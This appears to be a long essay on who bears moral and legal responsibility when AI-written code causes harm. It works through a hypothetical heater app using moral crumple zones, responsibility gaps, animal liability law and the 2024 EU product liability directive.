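Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the blame for a failure will go to whoever was closest to it, whereas a responsibility gap suggests that nobody will be blamed. In her account of the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and operators who believed there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. It later came out that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

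Elish finds a similar pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Even so, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief initially thought Uber was probably not at fault.

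She objects that these people took the blame for failures over which others had as much control or more. She does not claim that they did nothing wrong, and the operators did shut off the pumps. She notes that under the certification rules for aircraft autopilots, a system is working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly. Whatever goes wrong after that looks like the pilot's fault. A coding agent that asks permission before each command puts its user in a similar position, because the record shows that a human was in control even when the user was clicking "approve" for the fortieth time that morning.

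The comparison only partly fits most developers, though, because they normally have some time between getting the code and delivering it, while a pilot or safety driver may have only seconds to react. The term "crumple zone" describes a developer without that time much better.

### Which control, and which responsibility

Both premises use the word "control", which can mean at least three things here. A developer might control each line the model writes. They might control the process, by choosing the tool and the tests, describing the task and setting aside time to review the result. Or they might control the release, by deciding whether anyone else gets the code.

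The second premise is most convincing when applied to the lines of code, since a developer can ask for Celsius and still get Fahrenheit. How much influence developers have in practice is an empirical question. But the first premise is false if it demands that kind of control. The cook had no control over which mushrooms the stranger picked and was still to blame for serving them. A more believable premise is that people are to blame for a harm only if they controlled something that helped to cause it. With that premise, the argument works only if developers control none of the lines, the process or the release, and most developers control at least one of these.

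"Responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to blame or bound to compensate. Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often conflate responsibility with liability. Read as a claim about who must pay, the first premise is legally false. Someone who promises a particular result in a contract can be liable for missing it even if they could not control the outcome. The keepers of some animals must pay for damage they could not have prevented, and California has barred defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously.

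| How the argument uses its words | Premise 1: responsibility requires control | Premise 2: developers lack control | Does line 3 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To blame; control over each line | False | Largely true | Yes |
| To blame; control over the lines, the process or the release | Plausible | False of most developers | Yes |
| To blame; the broad sense of control in premise 1, the narrow sense in premise 2 | Plausible | Largely true | No |
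| Bound to compensate; any sense of control | False | Varies | Yes |

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the third version, in which both premises sound right because "control" changes its meaning between them.

Fairness doesn't support the version about compensation either. Somebody has to bear the 200,000 euro cost of the burns. If it is unfair to charge the employee or the firm for something they could not control, it is at least as unfair to leave the cost with the guest, who controlled nothing. Matthias mentions that society could instead spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But someone would have to set up that scheme, and until then either the guest or the people who supplied the app must bear the cost.

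### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Some developers have lost control by the time the harm occurs. The usual reply, which philosophers call tracing, is that they can still be to blame because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but was able to decide whether to drink before driving. Similarly, the apprentice in pragdave's title cast the spell before losing control of the enchanted broom.

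Tracing matters for someone who configured an agent months ago to approve low-risk changes by itself, or who took on a project too large for them to check. The employee in the heater case was in full control when they delivered the code, so tracing isn't needed there.

A drunk driver cannot foresee hitting a particular pedestrian but is still responsible, because accidents of that kind are a known risk. For the same reason, a developer is not excused just because nobody who sets up an agent can foresee a particular mix-up over temperatures. A better objection is that driving drunk is wrong even if everyone gets home safely, whereas using a coding agent is not wrong in itself. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice therefore works only if that choice was itself bad, such as letting an agent release changes to heater controls without any independent test.

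The developer may also plead ignorance. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) separates the control condition from an epistemic condition, under which a person must have known, or should have known, that the harm could result. Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. Goetze reports Michael Zimmerman's view that people are culpable for their ignorance only if it traces back to an act they knew was wrong. George Sher holds that people can be responsible without ever realising they were acting wrongly, if their ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are.

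An employee who knew it was wrong to skip the checks is to blame on either view. One who sincerely believed that the agent's own tests were enough would probably not be to blame under Zimmerman's, but might be under Sher's if the belief came from a habit of not thinking about other people's safety. Sher's view seems closer to how people treat professionals, since an electrician who never wondered whether the wiring was safe usually gets little sympathy.

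### Amends without blame

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but denies that this frees computing professionals from responsibility. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, everyone expects the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not do it. Parents who merely joined in criticising the child would seem to have misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement, which arises where it is unclear how far one's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does.

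Goetze thinks that people who design and use autonomous systems are entangled with them because their choices shape how the system responds and their professional role puts them in a good position to anticipate and correct harm. He concludes that they should explain what happened, fix the system and, where possible, compensate the victims. His earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations. A careful developer whose code still harmed someone could assume and fulfil the obligations without accepting fault.

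This describes decent behaviour well, and it explains why "it wasn't my fault" sounds inadequate from someone who then does nothing. It is less clear about how much a person owes. Goetze makes the duty stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity, so a programmer who takes pride in the craft seems to owe the most and one who doesn't care the least. *A critique of positive responsibility in computing* (2008) criticises an older, related view, arguing that computer professionals need defending against vague and impossible ideals. The charge of vagueness is fair here, because entanglement gives a freelancer a reason to apologise and repair the app but doesn't settle whether they should sell their flat to pay for the burns.

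Goetze objects that strict liability "solves the wrong problem" because it leaves open how to judge people morally. But it does settle who pays, which may be the problem that matters to the guest with the medical bills.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a different explanation of why nobody answers for computer failures. She described four barriers to accountability, which she and her co-authors updated for machine learning in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

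- *Many hands:* so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find whose fault a failure was.
- *Bugs:* programmers treat errors as a natural hazard that nobody can help.
- *The computer as scapegoat:* once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans behind it.
- *Ownership without liability:* companies claim property rights in software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

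All four barriers could appear in the heater case. They are reasons why a person at fault might never have to come forward, but they don't imply that nobody was at fault. The barrier about bugs also shifts over time because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, better debugging tools can turn an "inevitable" error into a sloppy one. If an agent can find a confusion of units in a minute for a few cents, it is harder to call that confusion bad luck.

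A defender of the gap can answer that this analysis assumes there was a faulty act. Cooper and colleagues partly concede this, since some errors do seem inherent in statistical systems. For harms with many contributors, they favour placing strict liability on whoever is best able to prevent them, so that victims don't bear the cost. This addresses compensation but doesn't settle who is to blame.

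Others think the gap is mostly an excuse. Goetze reports that Donald Gotterbarn accuses people who blame computers of dodging responsibility, and that Deborah Johnson would have every professional in the chain share the blame. Goetze replies that responsibility spread over a large organisation becomes so diluted that it is hard to say why any particular person deserves it. This is a real problem for a weapons system built by thousands of people, but a smaller one for an app that a single employee delivered. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) locates the difficulty in machines that have no human operator, such as an agent that keeps running after its owner dies. There may well be a gap in that case, but a developer who delivers an agent's code is still there to answer for it.

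*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises John Danaher's argument that responsibility gaps can be welcome when they relieve people of tragic moral choices, but deciding whether to test a heater is not a tragic choice.

### The employee with no time to read

In a variation of the heater case, a manager orders the employee at noon to have an agent write the app and to deliver all 6,000 lines by five o'clock. At 300 lines an hour, reading the code carefully would take twenty hours. The employee did not choose the tool, the deadline or the size of the job. They still control the release in the sense that they could refuse, but they might be dismissed for it.

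It is hard to trace the employee's responsibility back to an earlier choice here. They may have taken the job years before coding agents existed. They could have resigned when the new targets arrived, but it is harsh to blame people for staying in a job when they need the wages and other firms make the same demands. Coercion is a recognised excuse, but how much it excuses depends on how serious the threat is and how dangerous the software could be. An employee might be excused for delivering unread code for a restaurant menu if they feared losing their home, but not for delivering unread code for a radiotherapy machine because they feared a poor appraisal.

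The manager, however, chose the pace. Goetze would normally expect the computing professional to answer for a system, but makes an exception when a senior leader insists on deploying it untested despite warnings from technical staff. The firm is also a developer, and it could have allowed more time, charged more or turned down the work. So the argument from lack of control may excuse the employee without excusing the firm.

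The manager who sets the schedule may know nothing about code and so not understand the risk. The employee understands it but has no authority over the schedule, so each can point to what they lacked. If the employee warns the manager, the manager can no longer plead ignorance. A warning such as "Nobody has read this, and it controls heaters" takes ten seconds to type and is much easier than resigning, so it is reasonable to expect one even from an employee under pressure.

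Wang mentions proposals to give developers a right to understand the systems they are responsible for. Such a right would help this employee more than a lecture on professional ethics, because it would give them grounds to ask for more time. Without it, they have five hours, and could spend one of them testing how the app sets the temperature, since an error there could burn someone. They could then tell the manager in writing what they did not check.

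## Liability for animals

The law on harm done by animals is an old counterexample to the argument from lack of control. Nobody can fully control a frightened horse, yet its keeper may have to pay for the damage it does even after taking every reasonable precaution. This law does not apply to software, but it shows how lawmakers have dealt with something useful that acts on its own, and several scholars have proposed copying it for machines.

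### Wild and domestic animals

The Roman claim *actio de pauperie* went back to the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC. If an ox or other four-footed animal did damage, its owner had to pay for the damage or surrender the animal to the victim. The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, so the claim did not require one. Because owners could surrender the animal, they never had to lose more than that. A similar rule for software would do little for the guest in the heater case, who has no use for a copy of the app.

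English common law, which most English-speaking countries inherited, divided animals into wild and domestic. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a bear, was strictly liable for the harm it did, but the keeper of a domestic animal, such as a dog or a horse, was strictly liable only if they knew that it had a dangerous tendency. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". If the keeper didn't know, the victim had to show that the keeper was at fault, usually through negligence. The rule is popularly called the "one-bite rule" because an owner certainly knows about the danger after the first bite, but an owner can also know before any bite if, for example, the dog lunges at every visitor.

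The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the US version in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them. Under section 22, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. Section 23 extends strict liability to other animals if the owner or possessor knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies.

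Many US states have gone further for dogs. Section 3342 of the California Civil Code makes dog owners liable to anyone their dog bites in a public place or while the person is lawfully in a private one, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or what the owner knew. The rule has exceptions. In the California Supreme Court case *Priebe v. Nelson*, a kennel worker sued the owner of a dog that had seriously injured her while it was boarding at the kennel. She lost because the court held that people in her line of work accept the risk of a bite, as the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Marta Priebe v. Russell Nelson* explains.

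### The runaway horses in Mirvahedy v Henley

In England, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules but kept the division. A keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for any damage it does. Under section 2(2), the keeper of any other animal is strictly liable if all of these conditions hold:

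- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

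Judges have called this subsection opaque, tortuous and inept, mostly because of condition (b). The leading case is *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), decided by the House of Lords. In August 1996, three horses belonging to the Henleys broke out of their field in Devon and ran about a mile to a main road, where one of them crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. Something had terrified the horses, but nobody found out what. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate and the Henleys had not been negligent.

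The Henleys argued that their horses had no abnormal characteristic, because bolting is normal behaviour for a terrified horse. They lost in the Court of Appeal in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001), and then in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Condition (b) was met because horses are not normally in a blind panic but can be in particular circumstances. The Henleys had no idea their horses had panicked that night, but Lady Justice Hale held in the Court of Appeal that a keeper only has to know of the characteristic. Susan Henley, an experienced horsewoman, agreed that she knew frightened horses run away.

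Later cases show how much the strict rule still excludes. In the High Court's *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), an 18-year-old passenger suffered a severe brain injury when her taxi hit an escaped mare on the A3. According to the equestrian magazine Horse & Hound, the judge found that the mare had probably been standing calmly in the road, so panic had not caused the accident and the strict rule did not apply. The judge also quoted Lord Nicholls's example in *Mirvahedy* of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury may well be severe, but the keeper would not be strictly liable because the danger comes from the cow's weight, which all cows have at all times.

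In *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021), a horse reared and fell on a groom, probably because its heart or circulation was failing. The keeper knew that horses rear, and accepted that he would have been liable if this one had reared out of disobedience. But even experienced horse people did not know that a catastrophic internal injury might make a horse rear. The trial judge dismissed the groom's claim for that reason, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. A keeper is therefore liable only if they know what kind of situation makes the animal dangerous, though they need not know that the situation has arisen.

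Section 833 of the German Civil Code is stricter by default, making every keeper liable for the harm their animal does. According to The Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany*, the injured person does not have to prove fault. But keepers of domestic animals that serve their occupation, business or livelihood can avoid liability by proving that they supervised the animal with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. This defence can cover a shepherd's sheepdog but not a pet poodle. Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations offers much the same defence to all keepers.

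### Why the keeper pays

The Law Commission, which reviews English law and recommends reforms, gave the main reasons in the 1967 report that led to the Animals Act. It thought it reasonable for the keeper of a dangerous animal to bear the special risk of keeping it, and noted that the keeper can insure against that risk more conveniently than the victim can. It also said that an animal is like a trap when it seems harmless but its keeper knows it is dangerous, because other people have no warning. Lady Justice Hale added that keepers who know about a danger have more opportunity to watch for it and insure against it.

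These reasons are about the decision to keep the animal, which the keeper made long before anything went wrong. The Henleys could not control their horses that night, but they had chosen to have horses, benefited from them, and could have done without them. That explains why they had to pay, but it doesn't make them blameworthy. The trial judge found nothing wrong with how they looked after the horses, and it would be odd to think worse of them because something frightened the animals.

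*The House of Lords and the Animals Act: Closing the Stable Door*, a 2003 note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, gives two further reasons for strict liability. It seems fair when keepers can control the risk much better than potential victims can, as with exotic animals that the public knows little about. It makes economic sense when the amount of harm depends more on how many animals people keep than on how much the potential victims do. The note adds that the Act is only loosely based on these principles. They still suit unread code rather well, because the number of burned guests depends much more on how much unread heater software firms deliver than on how often people go on holiday, and the guests know nothing about the software.

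Other reformers wanted to abolish the special rules and rely on negligence. The Court of Appeal's judgment lists an English committee in 1953, a Scottish one in 1963 and the law reform commission of New South Wales in 1970. Lord Nicholls also set out the opposing policy argument that the ordinary risks of common animals are part of the give and take of life. He thought it was for Parliament to choose between the two.

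The argument from insurance also depends on insurers being willing to sell cover. After the Court of Appeal's decision, Horse & Hound's *Insurance costs set to soar* reported that the price of one type of public liability cover had risen from £15 to £30 within a year. A broker said that big insurers were leaving the market, though she blamed a general rise in claims as well as this case. A horse owner can probably afford an extra £15, but a freelance programmer who could not get cover for AI-written code would have good reason to object to a rule based on cover being available.

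### Robots as animals

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu applied this law to machines in *Robots as Animals* (2009), arguing that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, just as the owner of a domestic animal is. In a 2010 follow-up, their group distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions like those on dangerous dogs might suit the dangerous ones. Kate Darling makes a broader case for comparing robots to animals in her book *The New Breed*. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) presents it as an advantage that people can use the comparison without first settling how autonomous a machine is.

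Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, proposed a stricter rule for self-driving cars, modelled on the laws that hold dog owners liable without proof of fault. They reasoned that dogs and self-driving cars both act independently of their owners, can injure people when they do, and exist to serve humans. William Mattar, a law firm that summarised the article, asked whether serving humans is a reason for strict liability, given how many products do that. It is a weak reason. The more important similarity is that the owner sets the dog or car going, and it then moves among other people on its own.

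A careful owner would escape liability under the 2009 proposal but not under Duffy and Hopkins's. Both proposals follow animal law, which contains both kinds of rule, so comparing machines to animals is not enough to decide which rule should apply to machines.

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They agree that manufacturers should be liable for robots, but their reason is that robots are manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable. They argue that an animal's owner can only train a creature that nature provided, whereas humans create the whole robot, completely understand its circuits and write its software. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar objection to comparing machines with dogs.

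John Danaher defends the comparison in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He doubts that anyone completely understands a robot, because teams build robots out of parts that other people made, and some of the software is opaque. He also doesn't think that such an understanding would make anyone responsible. Scientists have mapped the neural circuitry of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but that doesn't make them responsible for what the worm does. Coding agents have since weakened Johnson and Verdicchio's argument further, because human coders did not write the heater app. Their argument is still reasonable against a tool maker, which did at least build and train the tool.

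Danaher also recalls the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Owners could control their animals much better if the law required such implants, but most people would think the implants cruel. So how much control we expect of a keeper depends partly on what we owe the animal. Few people would think it cruel to lock a coding agent out of a client's database, so it is fair to expect a developer to restrain an agent more tightly than a farmer restrains a bull.

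The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019) reports that the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone would rather make liability depend on foresight. He thinks Microsoft's liability for its chatbot Tay, which began posting abuse soon after its release in 2016, should depend on how far the company could have foreseen the abuse. He argues that people are rarely liable for what they could not foresee. But foresight can be more or less specific. Susan Henley could not have foreseen that her horses would panic that night, but she knew that horses panic. Similarly, developers cannot foresee a particular mix-up over units, but they know that such mix-ups happen.

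### Whether an error rate is a known tendency

If Parliament extended section 2 of the Animals Act to coding agents, the agents would probably count as domestic rather than dangerous, if only because so many developers now use them. Condition (a) would be easy to meet in the heater case, because any injury from a wrong heater temperature is likely to be severe. For condition (c), the courts accept knowledge of the species, so the firm would not need to know anything about its particular agent. The condition would be met against the firm if the employee running the agent knew that agents mix up units.

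Condition (b) would be harder to meet. Every coding agent makes some mistakes on every kind of task, so a general error rate is like the weight of Lord Nicholls's cow, a danger the whole species presents all the time. A more specific weakness would fit better. If developers knew that agents tend to confuse units when an app has to work on both American and European phones, that danger would arise in particular circumstances, like a horse's panic. Under the American Restatement, even this would not be enough unless the agent was worse than others of its kind, because the tendency has to be abnormal for the category.

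If tests showed that an agent got one task in twenty wrong, that error rate might count for less under the rule than a single well-known quirk. This distinction makes sense for cows, since a farmer can't do much about their weight, but less sense for software, because a developer who knows about a general error rate can respond by testing more. A version of the rule for coding agents would work better if it counted both general error rates and known quirks.

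The German exception would also treat hobbyists more harshly than businesses, though most people would probably want the reverse. The heater firm uses its agent for business, so, like the shepherd, it could escape liability by proving reasonable care, but it could not prove this after leaving 6,000 lines of code unread. A hobbyist who gave away an app would, like the poodle's owner, have no such defence.

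Treating the app itself as the animal has a more basic problem. Someone who sells a horse stops being its keeper when the buyer takes it over. When the guest was burned, the firm had already delivered the app and the client was using it, so the client looks more like the keeper and the firm more like a breeder. But the client didn't know about any dangerous tendency and would usually escape liability under condition (c), which would leave the guest with nothing. The rules on keepers were never meant for people who make and sell things, because the law has separate rules on defective products for them.

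### Code that stands still

A horse acts in the moment, and the Henleys could do nothing in the few seconds their horses took to go through the fence. Unlike a horse or Matthias's lift, the heater app was finished and had stopped changing before the employee delivered it.

Finished code can have hidden tendencies too. The heater app behaves well until a guest arrives with a phone set to Fahrenheit, just as a horse behaves well until something frightens it. But the employee could have found the fault in a minute by switching a test phone to Fahrenheit, whereas nobody would terrify three horses to find out whether a fence holds. Correcting the units also removes the danger for good, while no amount of training will reliably stop a horse from running away when it is frightened enough.

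This makes lack of control a weaker excuse for the developer than for the keeper. If the Henleys had to pay after doing everything reasonably expected of them, it is hard to see why a firm that checked nothing should escape liability by saying it could not control its agent.

But the same difference also weakens the case for copying the strict rule for wild animals. Strict liability matters most when reasonable care would not have prevented the harm, or when the victim cannot prove that care was lacking. If an afternoon of testing would have revealed the error, the guest may not need strict liability, because an ordinary negligence claim could succeed. The strict rule would mainly affect developers who tested thoroughly and still missed something. It might be right to make them pay, since the guest's injury is just as serious, but the argument would have to rest on who creates the risk and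 who can insure against it.

An agent that works directly on a live system is much more like a horse, because its commands take effect at once. Suppose the employee asks it to tidy up some old records in the client's bookings, and it deletes every booking. The firm resembles the horse's keeper rather than its breeder, because it was running the agent at the time. It could have given the agent a copy of the database to work on, or made a backup first, much as a keeper could have built a better fence.

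The defences in animal law would suit this case as well. Under section 5 of the Animals Act, a keeper is not liable to someone who voluntarily accepted the risk. A client who knowingly agreed to let an agent work on the live bookings might be in much the same position as the kennel worker in California. But that agreement would cover only the client's own losses, not those of the guest, who never agreed to anything.

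The Act also provides that when nobody has an animal any more, its last keeper remains the keeper until someone else takes over. If a similar rule applied to developers, a firm that forgot to switch off an agent could not escape liability by saying it had stopped paying attention to the agent.

Even here the comparison is imperfect, because the company that supplies the model can replace it overnight, while a breeder cannot replace a horse that someone else keeps. A developer may have used the current version of an agent for only a week, whereas Susan Henley had years of experience of how horses behave.

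## Liability for defective products

Under product liability law, people can claim compensation for harm from defective products. This law fits the heater case better than animal law does, because the firm made and sold the app. A manufacturer can be liable even for a defect that no reasonable inspection would have caught.

### From the maker's conduct to the product

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California decided *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong, but the majority still ruled for her in negligence because a jury could infer carelessness from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought that negligence should no longer be the basis of such claims. He argued that a manufacturer should be liable whenever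 a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it.

His reasons concerned mass production. People who bought from a local craftsman could look at the work and judge the maker, but a factory's customers had neither the means nor the skill to examine its products, and its methods were often secret. The manufacturer could anticipate dangers that the public could not. It could also insure against accidents that might ruin an injured person, and spread the cost over all its customers by adding a little to the price of each bottle.

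Traynor's view became law in California in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. William Greenman was using a combination power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. Experts testified that the screws holding parts of the machine together were inadequate. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that Greenman did not have to prove negligence. Most other American states followed.

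The European Community adopted a similar rule in a 1985 directive, a type of law that member states must carry out through their own legislation. An injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. Under this rule, the heater firm's liability for a defective app would not depend on whether its employee had read every line of the code twice or none of it.

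Traynor's reasons don't all fit the heater app. Like the waitress, the guest has no way to inspect what might cause an injury. But when an app is made for one client, there are no other buyers to share the cost of an injury. Insurance can still spread that cost, if the firm can get it. Coding agents make such one-off programs cheap to produce, so they may move part of the software business back towards something like handicraft.

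Coding agents also weaken the assumption that manufacturers know more about their products than the public does, since nobody at the heater firm had read the code. But the firm had the source code and could have bought a test phone, and it would be odd if a manufacturer could escape strict liability by learning less about what it sells.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. The new directive's articles contain the rules, and its recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot create duties by themselves.

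Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. The 1985 directive covered movable things and electricity without mentioning software, so lawyers argued about whether a program counted. Under recital 13, software counts whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service.

The same recital excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". A freelancer who hands over only source files might argue that this exclusion applies. The argument would probably fail once the client runs the program, since the recital treats software as a product partly because it can cause damage when it runs. But courts have not yet ruled on this.

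Under Article 4, a manufacturer is any person or company that develops or produces a product, has one designed or manufactured, or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on one. Recital 13 confirms that this includes software developers. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so the heater firm would be the manufacturer whether an employee, a subcontractor or an AI agent wrote its app.

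A freelancer who sells an app is therefore personally its manufacturer. An employee who develops one faces much less risk of liability. Read literally, the definition might include the employee, but Article 11 exempts anyone who proves that they did not place the product on the market, and the firm is the one that sells the app.

The client could also be a manufacturer. If guests install the heater app under the holiday company's name, the company presents itself as the maker, and guests can claim from it too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about businesses that sell an AI agent under their own brand.

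A client that uses its own coding agent to rework the app after delivery takes a similar risk. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, alters one or raises the risk. The client would avoid liability if it proved that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

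### When an app is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular guest hopes for or how hard the firm tried. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the likely users, reasonably foreseeable use and the other products that people will connect to it. A firm can easily foresee that a guest will use an American phone in a European holiday flat, and an app that burns someone who asked for a comfortable room is plainly less safe than guests may expect.

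Many bugs have no effect on safety. If the heater app displayed the wrong date, the client might have a complaint under the contract, but the app would not be defective in this sense. The directive therefore avoids the objection that a duty to deliver faultless code would forbid all large programs.

Under recital 31, warnings and other information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The firm could not escape liability by telling guests on the login screen that an AI wrote the app and that it may contain errors.

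Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The corresponding provision, Article 7, is milder and only lists a product's ability to keep learning among the circumstances that courts must consider. Even so, the recital directly counters Matthias's argument about the lift that changed its own program. The manufacturer would probably be liable if the lift crushed a passenger, but the executive who missed his meeting would still receive no compensation, because he lost only money.

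Recital 32 adds little to the guest's claim because the heater app doesn't keep learning. The guest can win without mentioning the agent.

### The manufacturer's control

"Manufacturer's control" is a defined term in the directive, with a different meaning from the control that philosophers discuss. Article 4 gives two ways in which a manufacturer can have it:

- (a) The manufacturer integrates, connects or supplies a component, including a software update, or modifies the product. It is enough if the manufacturer authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
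- (b) The manufacturer is able to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

Neither requires the manufacturer to understand the component or predict what it will do. If the firm's agent adds a ready-made code library to the app, and the firm ships the result, the library is within the firm's control even if nobody there has heard of it. But under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. If a guest links the heaters to a voice assistant that the firm never approved, the assistant is outside the firm's control.

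The term mainly affects how long a manufacturer can be held liable. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went into circulation. The new directive keeps this defence but withdraws it where the defect is due to software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or a lack of updates needed for safety, provided that these are within the manufacturer's control. If the firm delivers a faultless app in January and an update written by its agent introduces the confusion of units in March, the firm is liable for burns the error causes in April.

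According to Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. The manufacturer is still liable for harm caused by the lack of a necessary security update, unless the owner failed to install one. The heater firm could not use that exception for a fault present from the start. Even if it sent the client a correction and the client ignored it, the firm would remain liable to the guest, because under Article 13 a third party's failure to act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

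The directive ties developers' liability for later defects to a power they usually have. They may be unable to control what an agent writes, but they can often correct an app remotely long after selling it. One drawback is that a firm can limit this liability by giving up the ability to send updates. A firm that abandons its customers might then owe less than one that keeps supporting them, though both would be liable for defects present at delivery.

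### Proving the defect

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Many claims about software could fail for lack of proof because the claimant, like the guest in the heater case, has never seen the code. Article 9 therefore allows claimants who have shown that their claim is plausible to ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. In the heater case, this could include the employee's instructions to the agent, the log of its actions and the test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

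Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- (a) The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- (b) The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- (c) The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, so Gladys Escola would have had an easy case under the new directive. Heating toward 70 degrees Celsius when someone wants a warm room seems nearly as obvious a malfunction. Once the guest has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury, as overheating causes burns.

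If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example and adds that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The guest could probably do without this presumption, because a program written by an AI can be much easier to examine than the AI itself, and an expert could find a faulty temperature conversion in 6,000 lines of ordinary code.

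The firm may rebut any of these presumptions, but national courts could make that harder or easier. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty", and reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although European legislators apparently did not intend this. Jones Day is writing for businesses that may face these claims, so it has some reason to stress the danger.

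### Defences and contracts

Article 11 does not list careful work as a defence. A firm could show that its employee had read every line, run every test and asked a colleague to check the result, and still be liable if the app was defective.

The development risk defence comes closest to an excuse about control. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was within its control. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer actually knew. A confusion of Fahrenheit with Celsius would easily count as discoverable, even if the employee had no time to look for it or most reviewers would have missed it. As agents become better at finding faults, fewer faults will count as undiscoverable.

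Member states may remove this defence within certain limits. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

Article 15 also prevents any contract or national law from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Terms that provide the app "as is" and cap the firm's liability at the price may affect what the client can recover, but not the guest's claim under the directive. A court may reduce the guest's compensation if the guest was partly at fault, for instance by carelessly ignoring an update that would have prevented the burns.

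Contracts can still settle who ultimately bears the loss. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the guest can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a share from the others under national law. Whether the company behind the coding agent would be among them is a separate question. If a heater manufacturer builds a small software firm's app into its heaters, Article 12 allows it to agree not to recover its losses from that firm, though the guest could still sue the firm.

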